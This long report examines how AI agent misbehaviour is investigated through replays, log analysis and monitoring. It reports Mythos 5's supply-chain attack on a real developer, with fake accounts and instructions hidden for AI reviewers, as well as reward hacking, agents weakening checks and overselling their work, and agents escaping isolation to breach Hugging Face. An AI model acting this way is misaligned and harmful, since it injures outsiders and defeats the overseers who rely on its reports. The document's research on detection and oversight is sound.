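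Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for projects that matched the theme of the exercise, and found one maintained by a real developer. It then attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. It submitted a change containing malicious code, created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might review it. The attack failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

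A good accountability log would show nearly all of this, including which account submitted what and when, but not whether the agent had made an honest mistake. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if the testers had invented them. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes another passage in which the agent judged it more likely that GitHub was "genuinely real".

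### Replaying the attack

If a false belief explained the attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it. AISI tested this in experiments. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) summarises them, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full method.

A long run produces more text than a model can process at once, so the agent's software periodically replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. The researchers compacted the transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They replaced words such as "persona" and "sim" in the summary with neutral ones. Then they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real.

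From there, the agent continued for up to 50 turns. Another AI model generated plausible tool outputs, so nothing reached the real internet. The researchers ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of added information, from none to all 16 pieces, for a total of 225 runs per model. They counted a run as continuing the attack if the agent completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer.

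The added information did not change how often Mythos 5 attacked. With all 16 pieces in place, it continued in all 25 runs, which puts the true rate at about 86% or higher.

The researchers also directly questioned separate copies of the agent, which had the same summary but did not resume the task. With about four pieces of information added, these copies of Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but copies that resumed the task still attacked.

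Last, the researchers kept all 16 pieces and added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is alarming after so plain an order but a large drop from 25. This suggests that the agent was far more sensitive to a prohibition than to information that it would hurt someone. The order was in a summary of earlier work. Testers would normally put it in the main instructions, where it might have worked better.

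### Mistaken, careless or biased?

The replays make an honest mistake unlikely, but they leave more than one other explanation. The agent may have known that the maintainer was real and gone ahead anyway, or it may not have thought about this while working on the task. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about real-world harm. A direct question raises something a working agent may not be considering, which could explain part of the gap between the copies' answers and their actions.

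Järviniemi and colleagues favour a third explanation, motivated reasoning that let the agent carry on with its task. They asked the models whether the maintainer was real and found 15 kinds of invalid argument in the answers. The most common one, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so the maintainer must be an AI agent. Many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% of its answers, Mythos 5 also argued that dates in 2026 showed that the world was synthetic, although the model was released in June 2026.

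All the invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The maintainer was real, and reviewers may notice a bad argument more readily when its conclusion is false, which weakens this evidence. Stronger evidence is that less capable Anthropic models made fewer such arguments, so a simple lack of ability doesn't explain them. The pattern fits Baum's theoretical argument that training can reward convenient conclusions, but the researchers could not test the cause without access to Anthropic's training data.

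Other models showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

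### Anthropic's replays

Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct in the AISI incident "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic had already replayed a separate incident of its own, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public site that most Python software is installed from. In July, Anthropic had described this and two similar incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After the replays and other analyses, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

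When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behavior did not meaningfully change. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop. AISI's 16 pieces of information also look fairly unambiguous, but they did not make the agent stop. The two scenarios differed, and AISI put its evidence into the agent's summary of its earlier work, so it's hard to say whether the results conflict.

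Anthropic also varied what it told Mythos 5 about who would see its answers. The model was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see them. A reviewer who questions an agent should therefore record what the agent believed about its audience.

The same method gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but assumed it was in scope. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The two cases look alike in an accountability log, since each model broke into a system it had no right to enter. But the reruns suggest that clearer rules about authorisation would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, while more facts about the target would have done little for Mythos 5.

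### From one incident to a hundred scenarios

Replays of a single episode can't show how a model behaves elsewhere, however many there are. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a specified target, and tested eight models. They measured how often an agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge:

| Model | Runs with attempted delivery |
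|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The two models with zeros at the bottom gave different reasons for holding back. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical barriers, such as those an agent meets when it tries to open an account. Judged by outcomes alone, the two models would look equally safe, but GPT-5.5 might attack if the barriers were lower. This interpretation relies on the models' own reasoning, which may not reflect why they held back. A further experiment could test the interpretation by removing the barriers.

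### Asking the agent again

Reruns take time and money, so it helps to know when reading the log works as well. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, compared the two methods on agents that carry out tasks on websites. They used 2,183 runs by five models and tried to predict, partway through a run, whether it had gone off track.

One predictor used 31 features taken only from the log, such as repeated actions, loops and errors. The other measured how much the agent's answers varied when it was asked several times, at the same point and with the same context, what it intended, what it would do next and what it expected to happen. Large variation presumably meant that the agent was unsure of itself.

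Reading the log generally predicted failure better than the repeated queries did. The researchers scored each predictor by how often it ranked a failing run above one that was on track, so guessing would score 0.5. On live websites, adding the repeated queries to the log features improved this score for all five models, but only by 0.005 to 0.019. On a second set of tasks, adding them lowered the score for four of the five.

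This is a good reason not to query an agent repeatedly to find out whether it will fail. It has less bearing on misalignment, because an agent that games its tests every time would be perfectly consistent. Pan and colleagues changed nothing between queries, so they measured how consistent the agent was, not what it was responding to.

Questioning an agent can also change the behavior it is meant to measure. *Interactive Monitoring* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave some agents a harmful side task along with their ordinary work. A monitor could question them about what they had just done but could not stop them. The agents completed 46.0% of the side tasks when they only expected live oversight and 20.7% when the monitor actually asked questions. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is wide, from 8.7 to 42.7 percentage points.

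This helps with prevention, but it means the questioned run no longer shows what the agent would have done if left alone. AISI's method avoids this problem by questioning one copy of the agent and letting another work undisturbed. Shan and colleagues also found that the monitor's questions helped later reviewers tell which agents had a side task, but the agents' answers gave no consistent further help. A log should therefore mark every question a monitor asked, and reviewers shouldn't expect the answers to help much.

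### When the model suspects a test

The main objection to replays is that the model may notice the invented tool outputs and edited text, and behave differently than it would in real use.

A replay can overstate the danger if the agent thinks its surroundings are simulated, because the agent may attack more freely when it expects no real harm. If the agent thinks someone is testing its alignment, it may behave better than usual, and the replay will understate the danger.

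Both problems affected AISI's results. In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, its output stated that the tool outputs were fabricated, so the researchers left the model out of their main replay analysis. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. The objection is weaker for Mythos 5, which raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. But when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test, so a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

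Newer Anthropic models attacked far less and recognised the test far more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Anthropic has some evidence for training, from a separate evaluation in which adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning. AISI argues that nobody can confidently credit the improvement to alignment when awareness has risen at the same time. That seems right for the attack rates in these scenarios, since no experiment has separated the two explanations.

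One response is to make the test harder to recognise by starting from real work. To forecast misaligned behaviour, OpenAI simulates deployment using internal traffic from its coding agent Codex. A scenario drawn from real traffic should contain fewer signs of an artificial set-up than one that researchers wrote, at least at the start. Once the agent acts differently from the original agent, the recorded tool outputs no longer fit, and someone has to simulate the remaining outputs or run the tools again.

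Researchers can also vary the agent's suspicion that it is being tested, by adding or removing signs of a test, and see whether its behaviour changes.

An agent's statement that it is in a simulation is also weak evidence that it is in one. Mythos 5 wrote that nothing around it was real while it was attacking a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that apparent awareness of being in a simulation appeared in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. They recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even when the model has written that nothing around it is real.

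### What a replayable log must hold

A company can't decide to replay an episode after an incident unless its log already contains enough to restore it.

| Item | What to keep | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact context | Every token the model received, including each compaction summary | After compaction, the agent works from the summary and not from the full history |
| Model version | The weights or a dated version, and which safeguards were on | In the same scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted delivery in 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% |
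| Prompt versions | Standing instructions, tool descriptions and the version of the agent's software | A single added section cut Mythos 5's attacks from 25 runs in 25 to 3 |
| Sampling settings | Randomness, reasoning effort, and limits on steps and text | Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of 200 runs, which may have lowered its attack rate |
| Tool outputs | The complete output of each call, in order | A simulator needs them to invent replies that fit what the agent has already seen |
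| Environment snapshot | Files, permissions, network access and the system clock | Mythos 5 used dates and network records to argue about whether its target was real |

Even with all of this, a rerun won't match the original word for word, but it doesn't have to, because a probe compares rates. No one can save the whole environment, though. A company can copy its own files, but not GitHub or the developer who maintains a project there, so AISI had to simulate both.

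Redaction is another difficulty, because a company that strips personal details from its logs to protect privacy also changes what the agent would read in a replay. AISI and Anthropic let only a small number of researchers analyse the unredacted transcripts, and gave a larger group versions with sensitive information removed. All of AISI's published results come from the unredacted transcripts.

A company that rents its model may also be unable to run these experiments if the developer has withdrawn the version that was running at the time, even if the company has a perfect record of the context. Only the developer can prevent this, by keeping old weights for as long as someone might need to investigate.

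Researchers should log the replays as carefully as the original run, recording every edit, every replay and the rule for classifying the results. Otherwise someone could replay the agent many times, keep the version that suits them and discard the rest.

### Why a court may discount a replay

If the maintainer in the AISI incident had suffered a loss and sued, the original log would be evidence of what the agent did to him. A judge might reasonably question the relevance of the 25 replays, because they record what copies of the agent did to a simulated maintainer several weeks later.

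American courts generally admit an experiment that recreates an event only if its conditions were substantially similar to the original ones. Opposing lawyers would point out that a counterfactual probe changes a condition on purpose, and that AISI also reworded the agent's summary and invented its tool outputs. US federal evidence rules also largely bar using a person's other acts to argue that they probably acted the same way this time. It is unclear how a court would apply that principle to reruns of an AI model.

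Replays are more likely to help when a legal claim depends on what would have happened under different conditions. In a negligence case, the person suing usually has to show that the harm would not have occurred if the defendant had taken proper care. If the alleged carelessness was a failure to forbid attacks on outsiders, AISI's comparison is directly relevant, because the agent attacked in all 25 runs without an explicit order forbidding it and in three runs with one.

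## Experiments that compare many runs

A developer whose agent has worked on thousands of tasks already has plenty of evidence, in addition to any new evidence from reruns. Much of it is too weak to support a conclusion from a single episode, but it can become strong when combined across many episodes.

### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose Ana's company wants to know whether a model habitually games its tests. One weak sign is that the agent opens the test file before it edits any code, which honest agents also do for good reasons. With invented figures, say a model with the habit does this in 65% of episodes and an honest model in 50%. An episode with the sign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.65 / 0.50 = 1.3. If the episodes are independent, the ratios multiply, so 20 such episodes give:

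1.3²⁰ ≈ 190

If 5% of models have the habit, one episode with the sign raises the probability that this model has it to 6.4%, and 20 such episodes raise it to 91%.

However, each episode without the sign is evidence against the habit, with a ratio of 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7. In 20 typical episodes, a model with the habit would show the sign 13 times, and the combined ratio would be only 1.3¹³ × 0.7⁷ ≈ 2.5. Reaching 190 would typically take about 115 episodes. A company that kept only its suspicious episodes would badly overestimate the strength of its evidence.

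*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang et al., 2026) uses a running product of this kind to search for patterns in a model's behaviour. It compares the product to the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that there is no pattern. If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, so a large profit is evidence of a pattern.

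The evidence also has to be stronger if someone has looked for many patterns, because some will appear by chance. When Madras and colleagues let AI models search for patterns without correcting for this, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method. Their correction sets a threshold for the running product:

required evidence = K / (α × k)

Here K is the number of patterns tested, k is the number reported, and α is the average share of false reports that the researcher will accept. With α at 10%, Ana needs 10 if she tested only one pattern, so her 190 is enough. If she tested 100 patterns and reports only this one, she needs 1,000, and 190 is too low. The correction brought the share of false reports down to about the target, but the searches found 36% fewer real patterns on average for the same number of queries.

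### When episodes can't be combined

Ratios from different episodes can be multiplied only if the episodes are independent. Madras and colleagues assume that a model's output depends on its current input and not on earlier inputs or outputs. This assumption holds for a fixed model without memory, but not for an agent that reads notes from earlier episodes.

Shared tasks can cause the same problem. If all 20 of Ana's episodes come from one project whose instructions send every agent to the test file first, they count as little more than one piece of evidence, and the ratio is near 1.3. If they come from four such projects, the ratio is about 1.3⁴, or 2.9.

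An analyst also needs to know which task each episode belongs to, because without task labels they could easily mistake a change in the task for a change in the model. *Taxi* (2026) compares how often AI agents took different kinds of action while investigating possible security flaws. On a scale where 1 means an identical mix of actions, two models investigating the same flaw scored 0.58. One model investigating two flaws scored 0.29, barely above the 0.23 for unrelated runs.

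*BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, compares reward-hacking runs with honest ones only when they share the same model, type of task, dataset size and prompt condition. Reward-hacking agents more often marked experiments as worth keeping when the visible score was good. Ranking runs by the number of these marks placed a hacking run above an honest one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too weak to judge a single run, but it could help judge a model.

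As in the earlier lava grid example, more episodes don't help if they all come from tests and the model behaves well in every test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a misaligned AI that misbehaves only when it sees clear proof that it is deployed. Analysts therefore also need comparable records from deployment.

### Judging a run beside other runs

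An AI monitor may also recognise reward hacking more easily when it can see other runs. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested this with TRACE, a set of 517 transcripts of coding work. Of these, 249 are benign and 268 contain reward hacks of 54 kinds. An AI agent wrote the candidate transcripts, and three software engineers reviewed them and rejected about a fifth.

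The monitors were language models that read either a single transcript or a cluster of five or ten. They had to decide whether each transcript contained a hack and, if so, explain what it was, without seeing the list of 54 kinds of hack. GPT-5.2 did best, scoring 45% on single transcripts and 63% when it compared transcripts in a cluster.

These are macro F1 scores, not the share of hacks that the monitor caught. An F1 score accounts for both missed cases and wrong labels, and macro F1 averages the separate F1 scores for hacked and benign transcripts. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's flags on single transcripts were always correct, but it missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 percentage points when it read ten transcripts together, the largest gain of any model.

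Deshpande and colleagues also measured how cluster size affected a second score, which tracked whether the monitor named the right kind of hack. Increasing the cluster from one transcript to five improved this score by about 35%, and going from five to ten improved it less, perhaps because the extra text also added noise. All the models improved as the benign share of a cluster rose from 25% to 90%. A plausible explanation is that benign runs show the monitor what ordinary work looks like, and that it can mistake hacking for ordinary work when most of the runs contain hacks.

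This is encouraging for real use if most real episodes are benign. But a cluster of ten that is 90% benign still contains a hack, and many real clusters would contain none. The three best models all flagged the same 3.5% of benign transcripts. At that rate, they would jointly raise about 35,000 false alerts in a million mostly benign episodes. They agreed on 91% of transcripts even though they were often wrong, so they must have shared many mistakes.

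The monitors did worst on hacks that depended on context. They were fairly good at naming altered tests, but poor at naming leaked information or the misuse of tools. They also tended to clear an agent because the user in the transcript had accepted its work, a mistake they could easily make with Ana's lookup table.

### Finding tricks that nobody thought to look for

The TRACE monitors at least knew that they were looking for reward hacking. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, describe a tool that does not decide what counts as misbehaviour. It shows a human reviewer which actions are unusually common in one group of runs, such as those by one model. It works as follows:

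1. A language model summarises every tool call in two short lines, covering what the agent did and the likely reason. It leaves out names of files and projects, so that the same move in two projects gets nearly the same summary.
2. Another model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, called an embedding, with similar summaries getting similar numbers.
3. The software places the actions on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.
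4. For each point on the map, it calculates how much more densely one group's actions cluster there than those of the other groups.

The calculation in the last step is:

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − average of f(p) over the other groups

Here f_g(p) is the density of group g's actions at point p. High values appear in red on the map, and the reviewer clicks a few actions in the red areas to read the original tool calls.

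The tool led to the discovery of a previously unknown loophole in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code removed from a project. One cluster on the map for the model MiniMax-M2.5 consisted of commands for reading the project's history. The history still contained the removed code, and the agent had been copying it. After the maintainers deleted the old history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

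Zhong and colleagues also rediscovered a similar flaw in an evaluation on SWE-bench, where only 79 of one model's 4,006 actions read the history. When they showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of these actions, the model called it "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after reading a report of the flaw. In a third set of runs, on tasks that nobody could solve honestly, the map separated several tricks, including altered tests and code written for special cases.

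To estimate the saving in human effort, the researchers counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed case of misbehaviour:

| Test | In Hodoscope's suggested order | In random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| Unsolvable tasks | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 29 |

This reduces the reading by a factor of 6 to 23. The summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, where leaving them out raised the count from 3 to 31. The count measures how quickly a reviewer finds a first case, but it doesn't measure how many kinds of misbehaviour the reviewer never finds.

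Hodoscope works best with a suitable comparison group. If every model uses the same trick equally often, the map won't show a difference between them, and a trick that appears in only one run may not form a visible cluster. An unusual action may be innocent, so a person still has to judge it.

A company could give an ordinary monitor examples of what Hodoscope finds, but this can make detection worse. On the unsolvable tasks, six examples helped two weaker monitors but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's detection rate from 86% to 58% at a 5% false-alarm rate, possibly because it focused too narrowly on the tricks in the examples.

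### Why reading the whole log may not be enough

The obvious approach is to give every session at once to a model that can read very long texts. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested this on attacks that an outsider spreads over many sessions with an agent. In one example, the attacker makes requests that could each pass for routine work. The attacker asks which data sources exist, has the agent read a database configuration file, and asks for a summary "for documentation". Several sessions later, the attacker has the agent send the encoded summary to an outside address.

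The benchmark has 26 attacks and 28 harmless scenarios, half of which resemble attacks. Azarafrooz gave the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, three views of each scenario: each session separately, the full log in order, or only the 50 messages that a ranking program selected as the most surprising.

In a second version of the benchmark, another model rewrote the sessions that the per-session reader had flagged. It had up to six attempts to make them look innocent, and it had to preserve details such as web addresses and file paths.

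| What the model read | Attacks caught, original | Attacks caught, rewritten | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, attack-like work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The full-log reader caught five rewritten attacks that the per-session reader missed, but it missed three original attacks and six rewritten ones that the per-session reader caught. Every log fit in the model's context window, and the longest filled only about 15% of it. Azarafrooz attributes the misses to the difficulty of noticing a few suspicious sessions among many innocent ones.

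The 50-message reader did better with less information. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which limits what the best possible reader could learn from a record. An actual model can fall well short of that limit, so removing distracting text may help it. But selection can also discard something important, and the 50-message reader missed one rewritten attack that the full-log reader caught.

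A model that reads whole logs can itself be attacked. An attacker can split an instruction to the model into harmless-looking fragments and spread them over several sessions, so that the instruction appears only when the sessions are joined. An attacker can also add a final session to falsely claim that the earlier ones were an authorised drill.

These differences are only suggestive. Azarafrooz warns that the confidence intervals are mostly wider than the effects. For the rewritten attacks, the 95% interval is roughly 54% to 86% for the 50-message reader and 32% to 68% for the full-log reader. All the readers used the same model with first-draft prompts, and the scenarios were synthetic.

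The study concerns outside attackers, not misaligned models. An attacker's sessions are steps in one plan, and the evidence is in the user's messages, whereas a model that habitually games tests does so for many unrelated users, and the evidence is in its own actions. Selecting the 50 most surprising messages could easily miss a habit that looks unremarkable each time. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that a longer log improves detection, but it doesn't show which method would work best on a misaligned model.

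### Spotting a change over time

Comparing episodes in order can show when a behaviour began. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) simulates an AI system whose mix of permitted actions shifts before it starts taking prohibited ones. A monitor that compared the overall mix with the expected one gave a warning during this shift, while a monitor that counted only prohibited actions had nothing to detect until those actions began. The researchers built the simulation so that the shift came first, and a real system might give no such warning.

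A model may learn a trick gradually over thousands of training attempts, so it is useful to look for changes during training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on rewards from an AI judge to which they had added a known bias, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. They dated the start of reward hacking to the point where the biased score had diverged from the unbiased one and the trick had become common among high-scoring answers. This happened in six of eight settings, between training steps 68 and 478. A single self-praising answer would have been weak evidence of reward hacking. The method also relies on the unbiased score, which a real developer would not have.

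The researchers also built an AI agent that looks for this point in a log holding only the step, input, output and score. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends a fuller record, with one line for every attempt the model makes:

| Field | Use in an audit |
|---|---|
| Run, step and sample identifiers | Connect an attempt to the version of the model that made it and to later test results |
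| Prompt hash (a short fingerprint of the prompt) | Find attempts at the same task without storing the prompt each time |
| Full text and tool calls | Look for tricks, and apply a corrected scoring program to old attempts |
| Tool-output digest | Check whether the answer rests on what the tools returned, without storing all of it |
| Total reward and each of its components | See which part of the reward the model exploited |
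| Correctness, separate from the reward | Notice when the reward rises but the answers get worse |
| Errors and cut-off answers | Separate failures of the software from failures of the model |
| Reward version and parser version | Tell a change in the model from a change in the scoring |

The parser is the program that extracts the answer and tool calls from the model's text. If it starts accepting a format that it used to reject, rewards can jump even though the model has not changed. An analyst without the version numbers might mistake the jump for the start of reward hacking.

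Verma's advice comes from one practitioner's experience. In one of the failures behind it, a search agent earned points for correct answers and fewer points for citing what it had found and keeping costs down. The agent collected these smaller rewards, so its total reward looked good and would not, on its own, have shown that accuracy was falling.

Where full logging takes too much space, Verma suggests recording every attempt in evaluations but only a sample in training. This is sensible for common tricks, but if a trick appears in 50 of 10,000 attempts, a 1% sample will miss it about 60% of the time. Storing only a digest of tool outputs also saves space, but nobody can replay an episode from it.

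### What links one episode to another

An accountability log can identify every act, user and time in an episode and still be of little use for comparing episodes. The trace ID in ordinary logging software, for example, connects the steps of one run but not that run to others like it. An analyst needs the following links as well:

| Linking data | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and agent software | Evidence about two different models ends up in one total |
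| Task identifier and prompt version | A change of task looks like a change in behaviour |
| Setting: training, test or real use | Good behaviour in tests hides what happens elsewhere |
| Shared project, memory or files | Episodes with a common cause count as independent evidence |
| Parent episode and related sessions | Steps of one plan look like separate, harmless requests |
| Versions of the grader, parser and monitor | A change in measurement looks like a change in the model |
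| Number of episodes run, and the rule for keeping them | Nobody can tell a habit from a handful of selected cases |

Links between related sessions are the most sensitive, because privacy law may limit how far a company can connect one person's activity. Several other links don't require knowing who the user was. A developer can compare a model's attempts at the same kind of task using a model version, a task identifier and a random episode number. But the log must record these fields from the start, and it must include uneventful episodes, which an auditor investigating a single act would have little reason to keep.

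## What monitoring of deployed agents and incident investigations have found

Most of the experiments described so far used tasks that researchers had chosen, and many used agents that researchers had told or trained to misbehave. When agents do real work, nobody knows in advance which episodes are bad, so people can check a monitor's alerts but have no list of the cases it missed.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

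In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its staff use. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, received everything the agent saw and did, including its tool calls and reasoning trace. It read each episode after the agent had acted, and the more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. The monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local set-ups.

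OpenAI's monitor processed tens of millions of episodes in its first five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert, many because staff were testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rarer and more serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported through other channels, and some that nobody had reported.

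OpenAI concluded that its models could be too eager to work around restrictions when pursuing a user's goal. It had seen no evidence that the models had motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation.

Even a full transcript can leave a model's motive unclear. In one flagged episode, a user asked a model for the time hundreds of times, and the model began telling the user to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI thought the model was extremely confused, while some readers of the transcript thought it was trying to make the questions stop. Both explanations fit the transcript. To choose between them, reviewers would probably have to rerun the episode with different repetitive questions.

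Critics also worried that OpenAI was using one of its newest models to monitor other instances of the same model, because the instances might cover for each other if they began to scheme. An OpenAI researcher replied that several monitors, including older models, read every episode. Using several monitors makes collusion harder, though they may still make some of the same mistakes.

### How much a count of zero rules out

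Zero alerts at the highest level in tens of millions of episodes sounds reassuring. A standard approximation, the rule of three, shows how reassuring it should be. If a monitor finds no cases in n independent episodes, and it would catch a share s of any real cases, then with 95% confidence:

true rate < 3 / (s × n)

Suppose n is 20 million. If the monitor catches every case of scheming, the expected number of cases in the whole set is below 3. If it catches 10% of cases, the limit is 30, and at 1% it is 300. The formula gives no limit without a value for s, the share of cases the monitor catches. For coherent scheming, s is unknown because nobody has a collection of real cases on which to measure it.

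The employees' reports are a partial check on s because they come from a second source. But employees probably notice the obvious cases, which are also the easiest for a monitor to catch, so a monitor could flag everything employees report and still miss most of what a careful agent does.

This criticism of OpenAI's disclosure comes from a review written during a 2026 fellowship at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The review examined what companies publish about offline monitoring, in which monitors and people review an agent's actions afterwards. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published anything. Both test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts. Later filters can discard some of the flagged transcripts, and Anthropic does not report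 how many reach a person.

The review recommends that companies publish:

- the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that the whole system sends to human review
- the share of those that the human reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection.

It also asks companies to make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, because otherwise the second and third figures mean little.

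A company needs the first three figures together because losses at each stage multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company monitors 99.9% of episodes, its monitor flags 90% of attacks, 80% of the flagged attacks survive later filters, and reviewers escalate 90% of what they see. The company then acts on about 65% of attacks:

0.999 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.65

Someone who read only the coverage figure would get a much better impression of this system than it deserves.

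### Misbehaviour in 8,600 real coding sessions

In August 2026 the AI research lab Transluce reported much higher rates of misbehaviour in ordinary coding work. It analysed 8,600 real sessions from a public dataset called SWE-chat and from its own use of coding agents, looking for two behaviours. "Overselling" means telling the user that the work is more complete or better checked than the evidence supports. "Monitor evasion" means weakening a check on the agent's own work without the user's permission.

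They counted a case as severe if the conduct was flagrant or if it had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into live use. They built an AI judge to find such cases:

1. Claude Fable expanded a short description of each behaviour, with annotated examples, into a detailed rubric, which the researchers then edited.
2. They ran the rubric on 100 randomly chosen sessions, read cases that it marked severe, compared the results with a small set they had labelled by hand, and rewrote the rubric.
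3. GPT-5.6 Sol acted as a sceptic. For each severe case, it made the best argument that the behaviour was absent and then decided whether to overturn the judgment. The researchers read the disagreements and revised the rubric again.
4. Claude Opus 5 served as the judge.

The judge looks for overselling by comparing each of the agent's claims with the transcript. If an agent writes that all tests pass and the transcript contains no test run, the claim is unsupported. A good accountability log would be enough for much of this checking, because the evidence is in the tool calls and outputs. The reasoning trace helps when it shows doubt about a result that the agent then reported as certain.

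To find monitor evasion, the judge also needs the user's instructions and approvals. Skipping a check is excusable if the user knowingly agreed to it, but not just because the agent thought the check was unnecessary. In the earlier comparison of fields, approvals matter mainly to auditors, but here a detector can't classify the behaviour without them.

In SWE-chat, the judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. Agents that skipped a check often called this "pragmatic" or "expedient" in their reasoning, which suggests that they were too keen to finish and had no hidden long-term goal.

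One example of overselling would also have corrupted an accountability record. A user asked an agent to interview them about a planned product and write their answers in a file that other agents would treat as final. The tool for asking questions was broken, and all sixteen replies came back empty. The agent invented a choice each time and recorded it in the file as the user's decision. The empty tool outputs were the evidence that something was wrong, and an auditor who relied on the file would have held the user responsible for decisions the user never made.

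The 2% figures are rough. Almost half of the severe monitor evasion came from a single user's sessions, possibly because that user's instructions contained unusually explicit review rules for the agents to break. Many other sessions had no review process to evade. The judge also had trouble detecting lies by omission, and the researchers designed their checks mainly to remove false accusations. The study therefore probably missed cases, but it does not estimate how many.

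OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts amount to at most about 1 episode in 10,000, so the rates in SWE-chat are almost 200 times as high, or higher. The difference isn't a reliable measure of how much better or worse the agents behaved, because OpenAI and Transluce defined severity differently, used different monitors and monitored different kinds of work. A company could also change its published rate a great deal just by moving the threshold for an alert.

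### The Hugging Face incident and its early alerts

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, in an environment designed to isolate them from the internet. The agents escaped, as OpenAI describes in its technical report, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

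OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitoring on this evaluation. The 99.9% coverage it had reported in March was for internal coding traffic, which did not include these test runs. OpenAI concluded in its report that the guardrails in its products would have identified the activity as unsafe.

Other telemetry did produce warnings. The dates below come from the technical report, from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

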